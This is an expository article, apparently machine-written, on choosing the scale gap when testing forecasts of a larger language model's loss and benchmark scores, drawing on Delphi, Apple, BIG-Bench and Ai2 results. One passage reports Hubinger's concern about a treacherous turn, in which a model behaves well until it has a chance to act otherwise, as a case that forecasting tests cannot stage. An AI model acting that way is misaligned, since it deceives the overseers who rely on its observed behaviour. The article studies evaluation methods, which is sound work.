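# How large a scale gap to hold out when scoring forecasts of model behaviour

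## Testing forecasts on a larger model than the forecasters have seen

Developers of large language models usually train a series of small models before they commit to an expensive large one, and use the results to forecast how the large one will perform. Such forecasts can also test whether the forecasters understand why behaviour changes as models grow. If they do, they should be able to describe a larger model's behaviour before seeing it. Whoever sets the test has to choose how much larger that model is. If it is only slightly larger, anyone who can extend a line on a chart may do well, so a good forecast is weak evidence of understanding. Everyone may fail if the model is very much larger, and that result is no more informative.

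Delphi, a series of openly released language models from the Marin project, illustrates both problems. According to the Marin Community's model card, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team forecast how well the largest Delphi model would predict text to within 0.2% of the true figure, using 300 times less computation than that model's training run. That model solves 25.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard curve to the GSM8K scores of Delphi models that had used at most a thousandth of the largest model's computation, and the resulting forecast was 13 percentage points too low. Adding models that had used up to a tenth of its computation reduced the error only to 12 points. No single scale gap would have suited both measures, because the text-prediction forecast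 was nearly perfect across a 300-fold gap, while the GSM8K forecast missed almost half the true score across a tenfold gap.

### Prediction evaluations

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, written for the AI governance organisation GovAI, Alan Chan develops the idea of grading people on their forecasts of model behaviour, and calls this a prediction evaluation. Chan starts from a problem with ordinary model evaluations, which test for a particular capability or tendency. Users will put a released model in far more varied situations than any tester can, and it is often unclear how far the test results carry over.

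A prediction evaluation begins by giving the forecaster the results of a set of initial evaluations. In Chan's example, the forecaster is a developer who needs a regulator's approval to release a model. The regulator builds a second set, the test evaluations, from the same category of task but with a wider variety of inputs. It describes them to the developer in detail and keeps the developer in a monitored environment where nobody can run them on the model. The developer gives a yes-or-no prediction of whether the model will succeed on each one. Then the regulator or the developer runs the tests, and the regulator, acting as judge, compares the predictions with the results. Chan treats a score close to 50% as evidence that the developer does not understand how the model's behaviour generalises. The regulator might respond by asking for more evaluations, requiring closer monitoring or blocking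 the release.

Fifty per cent is a low standard, though. If the model succeeds on nine tasks in ten, a developer who always answers yes will score 90%, even if they understand nothing about it. Chan's appendix has a better standard, a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computation was used to train it. A developer who does worse than that group probably has little insight. The control group is important for tests across scale, because size and computation are what a forecaster needs to extend a trend line.

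The judge also has to stop forecasters from reaching the right answer without insight. Chan lists possible limits on what they know (such as giving them only a general description of the tests, only some of the tests, or fewer initial results) and on what they do (how much they interact with the model, how long they take, and how much computing power they use). Chan warns that the limits must not be so strict that accurate forecasts become impossible even for a model that people understand well. Accuracy may also vary too little between forecasters, or between models, to be worth measuring case by case, for example if nobody can predict these results reliably. Chan is also unsure that the exercise is always worthwhile, since a worried developer could run a wider range of evaluations instead.

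Chan's forecaster predicts the results of new tests on a model that already exists. In a test across scale, the forecaster sees the results of small models instead of initial evaluations, and predicts the result of a larger model that the tester has held out. The gap in scale between the small models and the larger one is then one of Chan's limits on knowledge, and both warnings apply to it. If the gap is too large, even people who understand the models predict badly, and if it is too small, everyone, including the control group, gets about the same score.

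### Training a similar model and looking

Chan credits an earlier mention of the idea to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who was doubtful about it. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger (2023) wanted regulators to examine whether developers understand their models, and considered forecasts of generalisation as one way to do so. One of his doubts was that skill at predicting cases testers can stage may not carry over to the cases that matter most, such as a treacherous turn, where a model behaves well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. Testers cannot stage that case in advance, since the model might, for example, wait for the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor.

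Hubinger's other objection, which bears directly on the choice of scale, is that a forecaster under no restrictions could "just train another similar model and see what it does". The forecaster would then predict accurately without learning why the model behaves as it does.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, addressed this in his own proposal. He suggested that developers should have to predict the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word, on prompts that a government supplies, without running the model. They could use other AI systems as helpers only if they could predict those systems' outputs to the same standard, which would rule out a near-copy that its makers do not understand. Turner saw a gap in this rule, because people might understand two helpers separately but not what they do in combination. After arguing with Hubinger about transfer, he also came to accept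 that passing such a test would not be enough to call a model safe.

Turner's rule deals with the objection in principle, but it is too strict for a test across scale. He thought that even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters was probably too hard for anyone to predict this closely without serious effort. If forecasters could consult only models they could predict that closely, they would have to ignore all the small models they are supposed to learn from.

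Holding out scale weakens the shortcut in a different way. The larger model may not exist yet, in which case nobody can look at it, and training a faithful copy would take as much computation as training the original. Forecasters can train a smaller relative instead, using up to a tenth of the held-out model's computation if the rules set a tenfold gap, or a thousandth if they set a thousandfold gap. As the gap widens, the relative takes less computation to train but resembles the held-out model less. On GSM8K, most of the resemblance had gone at a tenfold gap. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that Delphi models trained with less than a tenth of the largest one's computation got between 0.5% and 2% of the problems right.

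The tester can also train small models and examine them, extend the resulting trend, and use that as the control group's forecast. The test is then whether anyone improves on this baseline. The tester gives no credit for Hubinger's shortcut, because the baseline already includes it.

Models from outside the series are harder to deal with, because a public model as capable as the target gives away part of the answer however large the gap in computation. None of the small Delphi models did much better than guessing on hard tasks, so the Marin Community used other developers' models to work out how improvements in text prediction turn into correct answers. The most accurate GSM8K forecast from van Adrichem and colleagues also used a stronger outside model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was given the worked solutions. This was legitimate, since both teams wanted good forecasts, but a tester who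 wants to measure understanding has to decide beforehand whether to allow such models.

### Measuring the distance

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Developers usually estimate it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or another 4N.

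The visible models are those whose results the forecaster is allowed to see, and the target model is the one held out. The scale gap is the target's training compute divided by that of the largest visible model. The visible range is the largest visible model's training compute divided by that of the smallest. Both ratios can be very large, so they are easier to state in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousandfold gap is three orders of magnitude.

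In Delphi, for example, one of the models at the highest visible budget has 6.70 billion parameters and was trained on 6.96 billion tokens, so its training compute is about 6 × (6.70 × 10⁹) × (6.96 × 10⁹) = 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The target model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (25 × 10⁹) × (600 × 10⁹) = 9 × 10²² FLOP. The scale gap is therefore a factor of about 320, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. In parameters alone, the gap is less than fourfold. Because the two models differ mostly in how much text they were trained on, compute is the better measure of the gap when parameter and token counts are both available.

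Published figures for this gap differ a little. *Meta Models* (2026) gives 333, from the rounded budgets of 3 × 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) puts the largest visible run at 3.64 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which implies about 275. Some of the spread in figures like these comes from how parameters are counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, whereas later work on the Chinchilla model counted them. Those parameters make up a larger share of a small model than of a big one, so leaving them out makes a gap look wider. These differences hardly matter for choosing a gap, because every version of the Delphi figure lies between 2.4 and about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

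The visible range matters more. Delphi's visible models span a hundredfold range of compute, from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The forecasters had to extrapolate their curve by a larger factor than that.

### Loss and task scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14%.

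Loss falls remarkably steadily as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. Their exponent of about −0.05 makes that factor 0.89, a fall of 11% for every order of magnitude. The pattern cannot continue forever, as they acknowledged, because it would end at a loss of zero and no model can predict text perfectly. Later fits therefore add a constant. In the form that OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses, the loss at compute C is

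L(C) = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss, the part that comes from the unpredictability of language itself. The constants a, b and c all come from fitting the curve to the visible models.

The formula also shows how the gap affects a forecast. If g is the gap and C is the compute of the largest visible model, the target's reducible loss, meaning the part above the floor c, is L(gC) − c = g^b × (L(C) − c). If b were −0.15, a thousandfold gap would shrink the reducible loss to about 35% of its value at C. A forecaster who has c right but misjudges b by 0.01 will get the reducible loss wrong by a factor of g^0.01, an error of about 2% for a tenfold gap and 7% for a thousandfold one. The error grows slowly with the gap and applies only to the reducible loss. This largely explains why extending a curve works so well for loss, and why an accurate loss forecast, even across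 a wide gap, may be poor evidence that the forecaster understands anything beyond the curve.

People who worry about what a model can do care more about task scores, such as accuracy on an exam or the share of programming problems it solves. Task scores have a chance floor, which is the score a model would get by guessing. The floor is 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options and close to zero on questions with open-ended numerical answers. Small models cluster at the floor, where differences between them are mostly noise. On a thousand four-option questions, a guesser's score typically varies by about 1.4 percentage points through luck alone, enough to hide a real improvement of one point.

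Forecasters usually fit accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays low, climbs and levels off. If all the models they can see score at the floor, nearly any starting point for the climb fits the data. In one test, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on a set of competition mathematics problems. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%.

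The researchers avoided the floor by giving the models hints. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, another shows the solution with some of its words masked, and a third lets a stronger model influence each word of the answer. With enough help, even weak models score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly with both the amount of help and the training compute. The researchers fitted one surface to both quantities and used its value at zero help as the forecast. With the third method and Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the forecast was within 3 points of the target's 25.9%. The ordinary curve had missed by 13 points across the same thousandfold gap. The small models therefore did contain information about the target that was missing from their ordinary scores. Accuracy also depended on how many copies of each model the researchers trained. Averaged over nine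 choices of visible models, the error was 3.3 points with several copies at most of the compute budgets, and 10.2 points with only one copy at each.

### Trend fits, backtests and preregistration

A trend fit extends a curve through the visible models' results and uses no other knowledge of the behaviour. An informed forecast also uses knowledge of why the behaviour changes with scale. The hinted forecasts fall between the two because they come from a fitted surface, but someone had to realise that help and scale have similar effects before fitting it.

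Most published forecasts are backtests, in which the target model already exists and the researchers hide its result from the fit. Backtests take little extra compute, and researchers can test several gaps with one series of models. In *Meta Models*, for example, a statistical model called TabPFN corrected an ordinary fitted curve for the loss of Delphi models. Its average error was 0.005 nats at a gap of about 3, 0.006 at about 33 and 0.032 at 333, although the last figure comes from a single training run.

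A backtest leaves the target's result out of the fit, but the researcher can still see it. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their surface after plotting scores for the whole Delphi series, including the target. That is a reasonable way to develop a method, but it makes the result somewhat weaker evidence of what they could have forecast without seeing the target's scores. A preregistered forecast avoids this problem because the forecaster records it before anyone knows the target's result. The Marin team did this for the loss of its largest model, and OpenAI did it for some of GPT-4's programming scores. Preregistered forecasts are rarer because they are only possible when someone is about to train a large model.

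Preregistration does not settle which trend fit should serve as the control group, and that choice can change whether a forecaster appears skilled. On the seven held-out Delphi runs in *Meta Models*, a curve of the standard Chinchilla form missed the loss by 0.149 nats on average, while the Delphi team's own earlier forecast, also from a scaling law, missed by 0.018. A forecaster with an error of 0.05 would beat the first but not the second. Any score that compares forecasters with a trend, including the skill score used later to compare cases across gaps, therefore needs to use the best trend that can be fitted to the visible models.

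## Gaps of tenfold or less in BIG-Bench and Apple's benchmark runs

When the target model is only a few times larger than the largest visible one, a well-chosen curve usually forecasts task scores to within a few percentage points. The most detailed evidence comes from Apple. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted curves to the benchmark scores from 130 training runs. The largest model had 17 billion parameters and was trained on about 350 billion tokens. All the models shared the same type of architecture and training recipe, and the main series also shared the same mix of text, which was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning.

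The researchers tested the models on twelve benchmarks, including GSM8K, trivia questions, multiple-choice science exams and short programming problems. For models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, they proposed a formula with two constants for each benchmark:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q by the same factor. If that factor is two-thirds and a model scores 5%, successive tenfold increases in compute should raise accuracy to 14%, 26%, 41%, 55% and 67%. The gains start small, grow and then shrink, so the formula produces an S-shaped curve without a separate constant for where the climb begins. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero and a perfect score as one. They estimated the guessing score by training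 ten tiny models and averaging their results.

They then ran a backtest, fitting the formula to runs that had used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 2,000-fold range, and hiding the larger runs. The largest hidden run had used 6.7 times as much compute as the cut-off, and several had used less than twice as much. The forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

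A standard curve missed the largest Delphi model by 12 points across a tenfold gap, more than twice even the GSM8K error. The gaps are fairly similar in size, so the difference in error probably comes more from the visible models. Most of Delphi's visible models solved no more than 2% of the problems. Krajewski and colleagues avoided this by using only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance.

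### Different curves with similar errors

Krajewski and colleagues compared their two-constant formula with the broken power law, which has six constants and lets the trend change slope once as compute increases. The broken power law's average error on the same targets was 2.5 points, half a point higher than the simpler formula's. Each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks.

They also tried adding an extra constant to the simple formula as a ceiling, because some benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions that even an ideal model would be marked wrong on. With the ceiling, the average error across the twelve benchmarks was 1.5 points.

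| Average error on the held-out models, in percentage points | Simple power law | Broken power law | Simple power law with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 1.9 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing everyday scenes) | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
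| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| All twelve benchmarks | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

These averages are too close together to rank forecasters. On GSM8K, the fitted ceiling was 100%, which makes the third formula identical to the first. The error still moved from 5.6 to 6.4 points, apparently because the researchers fitted the two with different numerical procedures. This 0.8-point change is larger than the half-point difference between the simple and the broken power law.

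A small error also doesn't show that the forecaster was right about where progress on the benchmark stops. On WebQS, the third formula was off by only 0.3 points, but its fitted ceiling was 51%, which Krajewski and colleagues considered unlikely to be correct. If the real ceiling is much higher, the formula will eventually predict scores that are far too low as models grow. The forecast covered less than one order of magnitude, which was too small a gap for a wrong ceiling to cause a large error.

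As with loss, a slightly wrong exponent causes little error across a small gap. Suppose a target scores 80%, and a forecaster sets α too low by 0.02 but has the largest visible model's score right. Across a 6.7-fold gap, −log Q comes out 4% too high, which makes the forecast 0.7 points too low. Across a thousandfold gap, the same mistake makes it 2.6 points too low. On a benchmark of a thousand questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 80% by about 1.3 points, so a single result could easily hide the 0.7-point error.

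A small gap can still expose a poor method. Krajewski and colleagues also tested two-stage forecasts, which use compute to predict the probability a model will give to the correct answers, then convert that probability into accuracy. The simple and broken power laws had average errors of 1.5 and 2.0 points, while the two-stage methods averaged 4.4 points with a straight-line conversion and 4.7 with an S-shaped one. The researchers think errors in the first stage grow in the second. A two-stage forecast would therefore make a poor control group, since an entrant could beat it by about three points just by choosing a better curve.

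The broken power law fit the visible models' scores more closely than the simple one, with a typical deviation of 0.7 points against 1.1, yet it forecast the larger models slightly less well. A
close fit to the visible models therefore doesn't reliably show which curve to use. A tester can choose more safely by hiding the largest visible models, checking which curve predicts them best, and fixing that curve as the baseline before anyone sees the target.

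### Moving the cut-off

The 6.7-fold gap depends on where the researchers split their runs. In an appendix, they tried other cut-offs, the lowest at 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With that cut-off, the largest run, at 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, used about 630 times as much compute as any run in the fit. They counted a forecast as a success if its average error was below 10% of the true score, and estimated for each benchmark how much compute the models in the fit needed before a forecast was more likely to succeed than fail.

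The simple power law performed best, with low errors at most cut-offs on most benchmarks, and the broken power law was nearly as good. The two-stage methods became reliable only at a much higher cut-off. For every method, the compute needed for a reliable fit depended on the benchmark, and fits below that threshold were brittle. The researchers recommend that published forecasts state the threshold.

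Lowering the cut-off from 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP widens the gap, but it also shrinks the visible range from 2,000-fold to 20-fold, and the models that remain visible score closer to chance. Any of these three changes could make a forecast worse, so this exercise does not isolate the effect of the gap. The errors are also averaged over all the runs above the cut-off, including those just above it, so a low average error at a low cut-off does not show that the curve predicted the largest model accurately. Measuring the error separately at each gap within one model family, as researchers have done with the Pythia models, gives a clearer answer.

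The visible models and the target can also differ in more than compute. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series on C4, a collection of web text, the formula still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed around chance. A curve fitted to the first series would have been badly wrong about those scores at any scale gap, even zero. A forecaster who knew that C4 contained little code or mathematics could have avoided the mistake.

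### An earlier backtest on BIG-Bench

Apple's models were unusually uniform. David Owen ran an earlier backtest on a much more mixed collection, with results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published it as *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). Owen's main benchmark was BIG-Bench, a large set of tasks that researchers from many institutions contributed, ranging from arithmetic and logic to linguistics and social bias. BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of its more difficult tasks.

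Raw compute is a poor way to compare the models in such a collection, because some developers trained large models on relatively little text and so got less performance from the same compute. Owen therefore used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then calculated how much compute a model with the best balance of the two would have needed to reach that loss. He fitted an S-curve to the scores of models at the lower end of this adjusted compute scale and used it to forecast the scores of the models above them.

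Across a tenfold gap, the S-curve's predictions of aggregate benchmark scores, such as the average over BIG-Bench Hard, were off by 6 percentage points on average. That is about three times Apple's error on single benchmarks. The wider gap probably explains part of the difference, since Owen found that errors grew gradually as the gap widened. The mix of architectures must also have contributed, because models with the same adjusted compute can differ in their training text and methods. A mixed set of models therefore gives a tester a weaker baseline than a uniform series.

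As with Delphi, forecasting was difficult when all the visible models were weak. The number of models also mattered. Earlier analysts had looked at only a few models and concluded that scale did not predict performance, but in Owen's larger collection the relationship was clear for many of the same kinds of task.

He got less consistent results when he forecast BIG-Bench tasks one at a time. The S-curve still did clearly better than chance, and better than a simple baseline that used each task's average score. Its error was below 10% on more than half of the tasks, but some of the others had very large errors, especially those scored as multiple choice. An average over tasks therefore hides the fact that a forecaster had little room to improve on the curve for most tasks but a lot of room for a minority.

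### Why averages are easier to forecast

Averaging helps partly because independent errors tend to cancel. If the forecasts for n tasks have independent errors of typical size s, the error in the average is typically s/√n, or about a fifth of s for 24 tasks. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that accuracy on a single task varies considerably between saved versions of a model during training, particularly for small models. Averaging largely cancels this noise, which gives a smoother set of points for fitting the trend.

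A model that is better than expected tends to be better at many things, so forecast errors on different benchmarks are not fully independent, and averaging cancels less of them than it otherwise would. In the Apple runs, Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula to the average of ten benchmarks, leaving out GSM8K and a hard programming test, and missed the held-out models by 1.2 points of rescaled accuracy. Their separate forecasts for the same ten benchmarks, converted to rescaled accuracy, missed by about 2.2 points on average. If those errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced the miss to roughly 0.7 points.

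Averaging also hides differences in when tasks improve. Suppose a benchmark has 24 tasks, and scores on each one jump from 0 to 100 at a different level of compute. The average then rises in steps of about 4 points, and a smooth curve fits it well. If six of the tasks jump within the next tenfold increase in compute, a trend fit may correctly forecast that the average will rise by 25 points. But a forecaster who applied that rise to each unsolved task would be wrong on every one, because six would gain 100 points and the others would gain nothing.

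The curve in this example shows how many tasks will change, but not which ones. To predict which, a forecaster has to know something about the tasks, such as what steps they involve and which of those steps smaller models can already do. That knowledge would not improve the forecast of the average, so a tester who scores only the average would give no credit for it.

Large differences between tasks are common. Krajewski and colleagues compared models' accuracy on each subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with their overall MMLU scores. Accuracy in sociology accounted for 99% of the variation in the overall score, college chemistry for 40% and professional law for none. A perfect forecast of the overall score would have been almost no help in predicting accuracy in professional law. The same problem can recur within a subject, because each subject's score is an average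 over questions.

### What an informed forecaster can add at a small gap

Some recent evidence suggests that forecasters can beat a trend fit on a single task by using information about that task. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave a model worked solutions and measured how well it predicted each word. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the important steps when it reads them. The researchers computed 80 versions of this measure, which differed in what they counted and which words they weighted most. For each task, they chose the version whose early trend best predicted its own later values, and used it to forecast accuracy.

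The new method was tested on saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It forecast the model's accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million training steps using only results from the first 80,000, so the target was about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 points, against 5.5 for an S-curve fitted to compute and 5.9 for a forecast based on loss. On HellaSwag, the new method missed by 0.3 points and the S-curve by 10.5.

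However, the new method was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten benchmarks. Choosing the better of the two older forecasts for each benchmark in hindsight would have given an average error of 3.1 points, so much of the new method's improvement came from avoiding occasional large misses. The test also followed one model through its training, and Patel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the same curves extend from small models to larger ones.

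Like the hinted forecasts for Delphi, this method falls between a trend fit and an informed forecast, and a tester could reasonably add it to the baseline. To beat the baseline, an entrant would then need information beyond what is in the scores and worked solutions.

Forecasts can also draw on results from other models. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a small neural network on more than 56,000 BIG-Bench results from six model families. It predicted a model's score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of examples in the prompt. Its typical error on results held out at random was below 5 points. It did well even on some arithmetic tasks where scores jump suddenly, probably because its training data included the same jump in other families or with a different number of examples. It did best when it had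 been trained on a similar task or a related family.

Predicting a larger model was much harder. Ye and colleagues hid all the results for the largest model in Google's PaLM family, which has about nine times as many parameters as the next largest and was trained on the same amount of text. The network predicted these results poorly, even though it had thousands of results from other models and from smaller versions of PaLM. Its predictions improved considerably when the researchers let it train on a tenth of the hidden results, or when they used that tenth only to choose which version of the network to keep. A tester who holds out a model this much larger than the others should therefore hide all of its task scores, since even a small sample can make the rest much easier to predict.

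## Gaps of 20 to 300 times in open model suites

When the target is twenty or more times larger than any visible model, forecasts of loss hold up much better than forecasts of task scores. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues found this early on in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (released in 2024, published in 2025). They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They forecast the loss of two large runs from experiments using 300 times less compute. To forecast the same two models' average error rate on 17 tasks, they needed experiments using only 20 times less compute.

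One target had 6.9 billion parameters and saw 138 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best balance for its compute. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and saw 900 billion tokens, about 32 times the usual ratio. Developers often over-train small models in this way because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. To cover both targets with one fit, Gadre and colleagues wrote the loss in terms of compute C and tokens per parameter M:

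L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η

E is the irreducible loss, and a, b and η are fitted constants. Over-training changes the part in brackets but not the exponent. An over-trained model therefore has a higher loss than a balanced one with the same compute, but the reducible part of its loss falls at the same rate as compute grows. A forecaster can therefore measure the effect of over-training on loss in very small models and apply it to large ones.

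For the tasks they used a second formula, which converts loss into an average error rate:

Error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is roughly the error rate of a model that guesses, and k and γ are fitted constants. The formula may explain why the task forecast needed larger visible models. If γ is 2, lowering the loss from 4 to 3.5 nats changes the exponential term by 0.0006, while lowering it from 2.5 to 2 nats changes it by 0.012, or 20 times as much. It is therefore very hard to estimate k and γ from models with high loss. Gadre and colleagues also made the problem easier by averaging, and by keeping only tasks on which a small model already scored well above chance.

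### The cost of Ai2's ladder and the size of its largest model

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, tried to forecast performance on individual tasks instead. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained a "ladder" of small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on one, two, five and ten times the balanced amount of text. They then used the ladder to forecast two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion.

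The ladder's models together took about 1% of the compute of the two targets, but the scale gap is measured from the largest of them. That model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 260 billion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The smaller target used 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP and the larger one 3.9 × 10²³, so the gaps were about 80 and 190. If a ladder uses a fraction f of the target's compute, and its largest model uses a share s of the ladder's compute, the gap is 1/(f × s). For the 13-billion-parameter target, f was about 1.4% and s about 38%. Using all of the ladder's compute to train one large model would have narrowed that gap to about 75, but one model gives no trend to extend.

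The compute gap also understates the extrapolation in this case, because the forecast had to extrapolate in over-training as well as in size. The targets were trained on about 570 and 385 tokens per parameter, whereas the ladder stopped at 200.

Bhagia and colleagues first forecast the loss on the correct answers to a task's questions from the number of parameters and tokens, then used an S-curve to convert that loss into accuracy. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 points. That is about as good as Apple's direct fits across less than one order of magnitude, and much better than Apple's own two-step forecasts. On four other tasks, the average error was 6.9 points.

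The tasks with large errors were often those where the target's score varied most across its last few saved versions. Some of the 6.9 points is therefore noise in the target's score, which forecasters could not remove by understanding the model better. A tester can reduce this noise by averaging the target's scores over its last several saved versions before scoring any forecasts.

Removing models from the ladder to save compute made the forecasts worse. The researchers also tried using compute instead of separate parameter and token counts, using general loss instead of task loss, and predicting accuracy in one step. Each alternative helped on some tasks. The original method worked well on the tasks they cared about most, such as MMLU and HellaSwag's everyday scenes. A control group that uses one method for every task will therefore be weaker on some tasks than it needs to be.

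### Delphi's recipe and its loss forecast

Marin's preregistered forecast for Delphi, published in May 2026, covers a wider gap than the ladder. It relies on a recipe that sets every training choice from the compute budget, so that the models on the curve differ as little as possible except in scale. According to Marin Community, all Delphi models have the same type of architecture as the open Qwen 3 models and share one training mixture of web pages, code and mathematical text.

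The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model's weights, and its best value falls as training gets longer. If the larger models ran with an increasingly unsuitable learning rate, their losses would drift above the curve, and the forecast would fail for a reason unrelated to what larger models can learn. Marin's recipe multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. The factor is 0.74 for a model trained on 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the target, which was trained on 628 billion by the count in Marin's *About Delphi*. The optimiser, which updates the weights, also keeps each weight matrix at its initial overall size. This removes the need for weight decay, a setting that developers might otherwise have to retune as models grow.

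The visible models were 81 runs at seven compute budgets. At each budget, the team trained models of several sizes and gave the larger ones less text, so that all of them used the same compute. A model that is too small for its budget lacks capacity, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the best size lies in between. The 6.7-billion-parameter model from the first section is far larger than the best size for its budget, with only about one token per parameter, compared with 25 for the target. Comparing the best results across the seven budgets shows how the lowest achievable loss falls with compute, and the team extended that trend to 10²³ FLOP.

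Marin's "300× less compute" makes sense as a scale gap, because the largest visible budget was about 300 times smaller than the target's. But the fit used many runs, and their total compute was larger. If the 81 runs were spread roughly evenly across budgets, about a dozen were at the top budget, and those alone would have used around a thirtieth of the target's compute. Somebody planning a similar test would therefore need considerably more than a three-hundredth of the target's compute.

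The forecast missed the target's loss by 0.2%. For a loss between 2 and 3 nats, that is an error of 0.004 to 0.006 nats, which is very small for a gap of two and a half orders of magnitude, but it is a single result. The seven held-out runs consisted of three repeats at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and the one at 10²³. In its comparison, *Meta Models* reports that the team's forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average across all seven. If both figures refer to the same measure of loss, the forecasts for the six smaller runs must have been worse on average than the one for the largest, although the gaps were narrower. The 0.2% error was therefore probably small partly by luck, and 0.018 nats is a better guide to the accuracy to expect from the method.

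*Meta Models* also shows that checking a forecast inside the visible range can make a forecaster badly overconfident. It hid one compute budget at a time from its most accurate method and predicted it from the others, with an average error of 0.004 nats. At the full gap, the same method missed by 0.032 nats, about seven times as much. The check may not help much in choosing a curve either, because *Ambiguous Fits* shows that quite different curves can fit the same small runs about equally well.

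The visible models nearest the target seem to matter most. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* makes a related forecast, predicting the Delphi models' loss on mathematical text after further specialised training. Readers can lower the cut-off for the visible models and see how the predictions at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP change. Removing just the largest visible run makes the predictions worse, and the fit breaks down if the cut-off drops much further. As in Apple's runs, a lower cut-off also shortens the visible range, so the wider gap may not be the only cause of the worse predictions.

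### Later forecasts for mixture-of-experts models

All the Delphi models are dense, which means they use every parameter for every token. Marin has since made forecasts for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Developers estimate such a model's training compute from its active parameters, the ones that process a given token. A model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, took about 10²³ FLOP to train on a trillion tokens.

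This run landed within 1% of its preregistered loss (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). The forecast was 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*), so the error was at most about 0.023 nats. A second model, Snowball, which has 67 billion parameters with 2 billion active and used slightly more compute, also finished within 1% of its target (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). These results are less striking than the 0.2%, but they are reassuring because there are two of them and they come from a new architecture.

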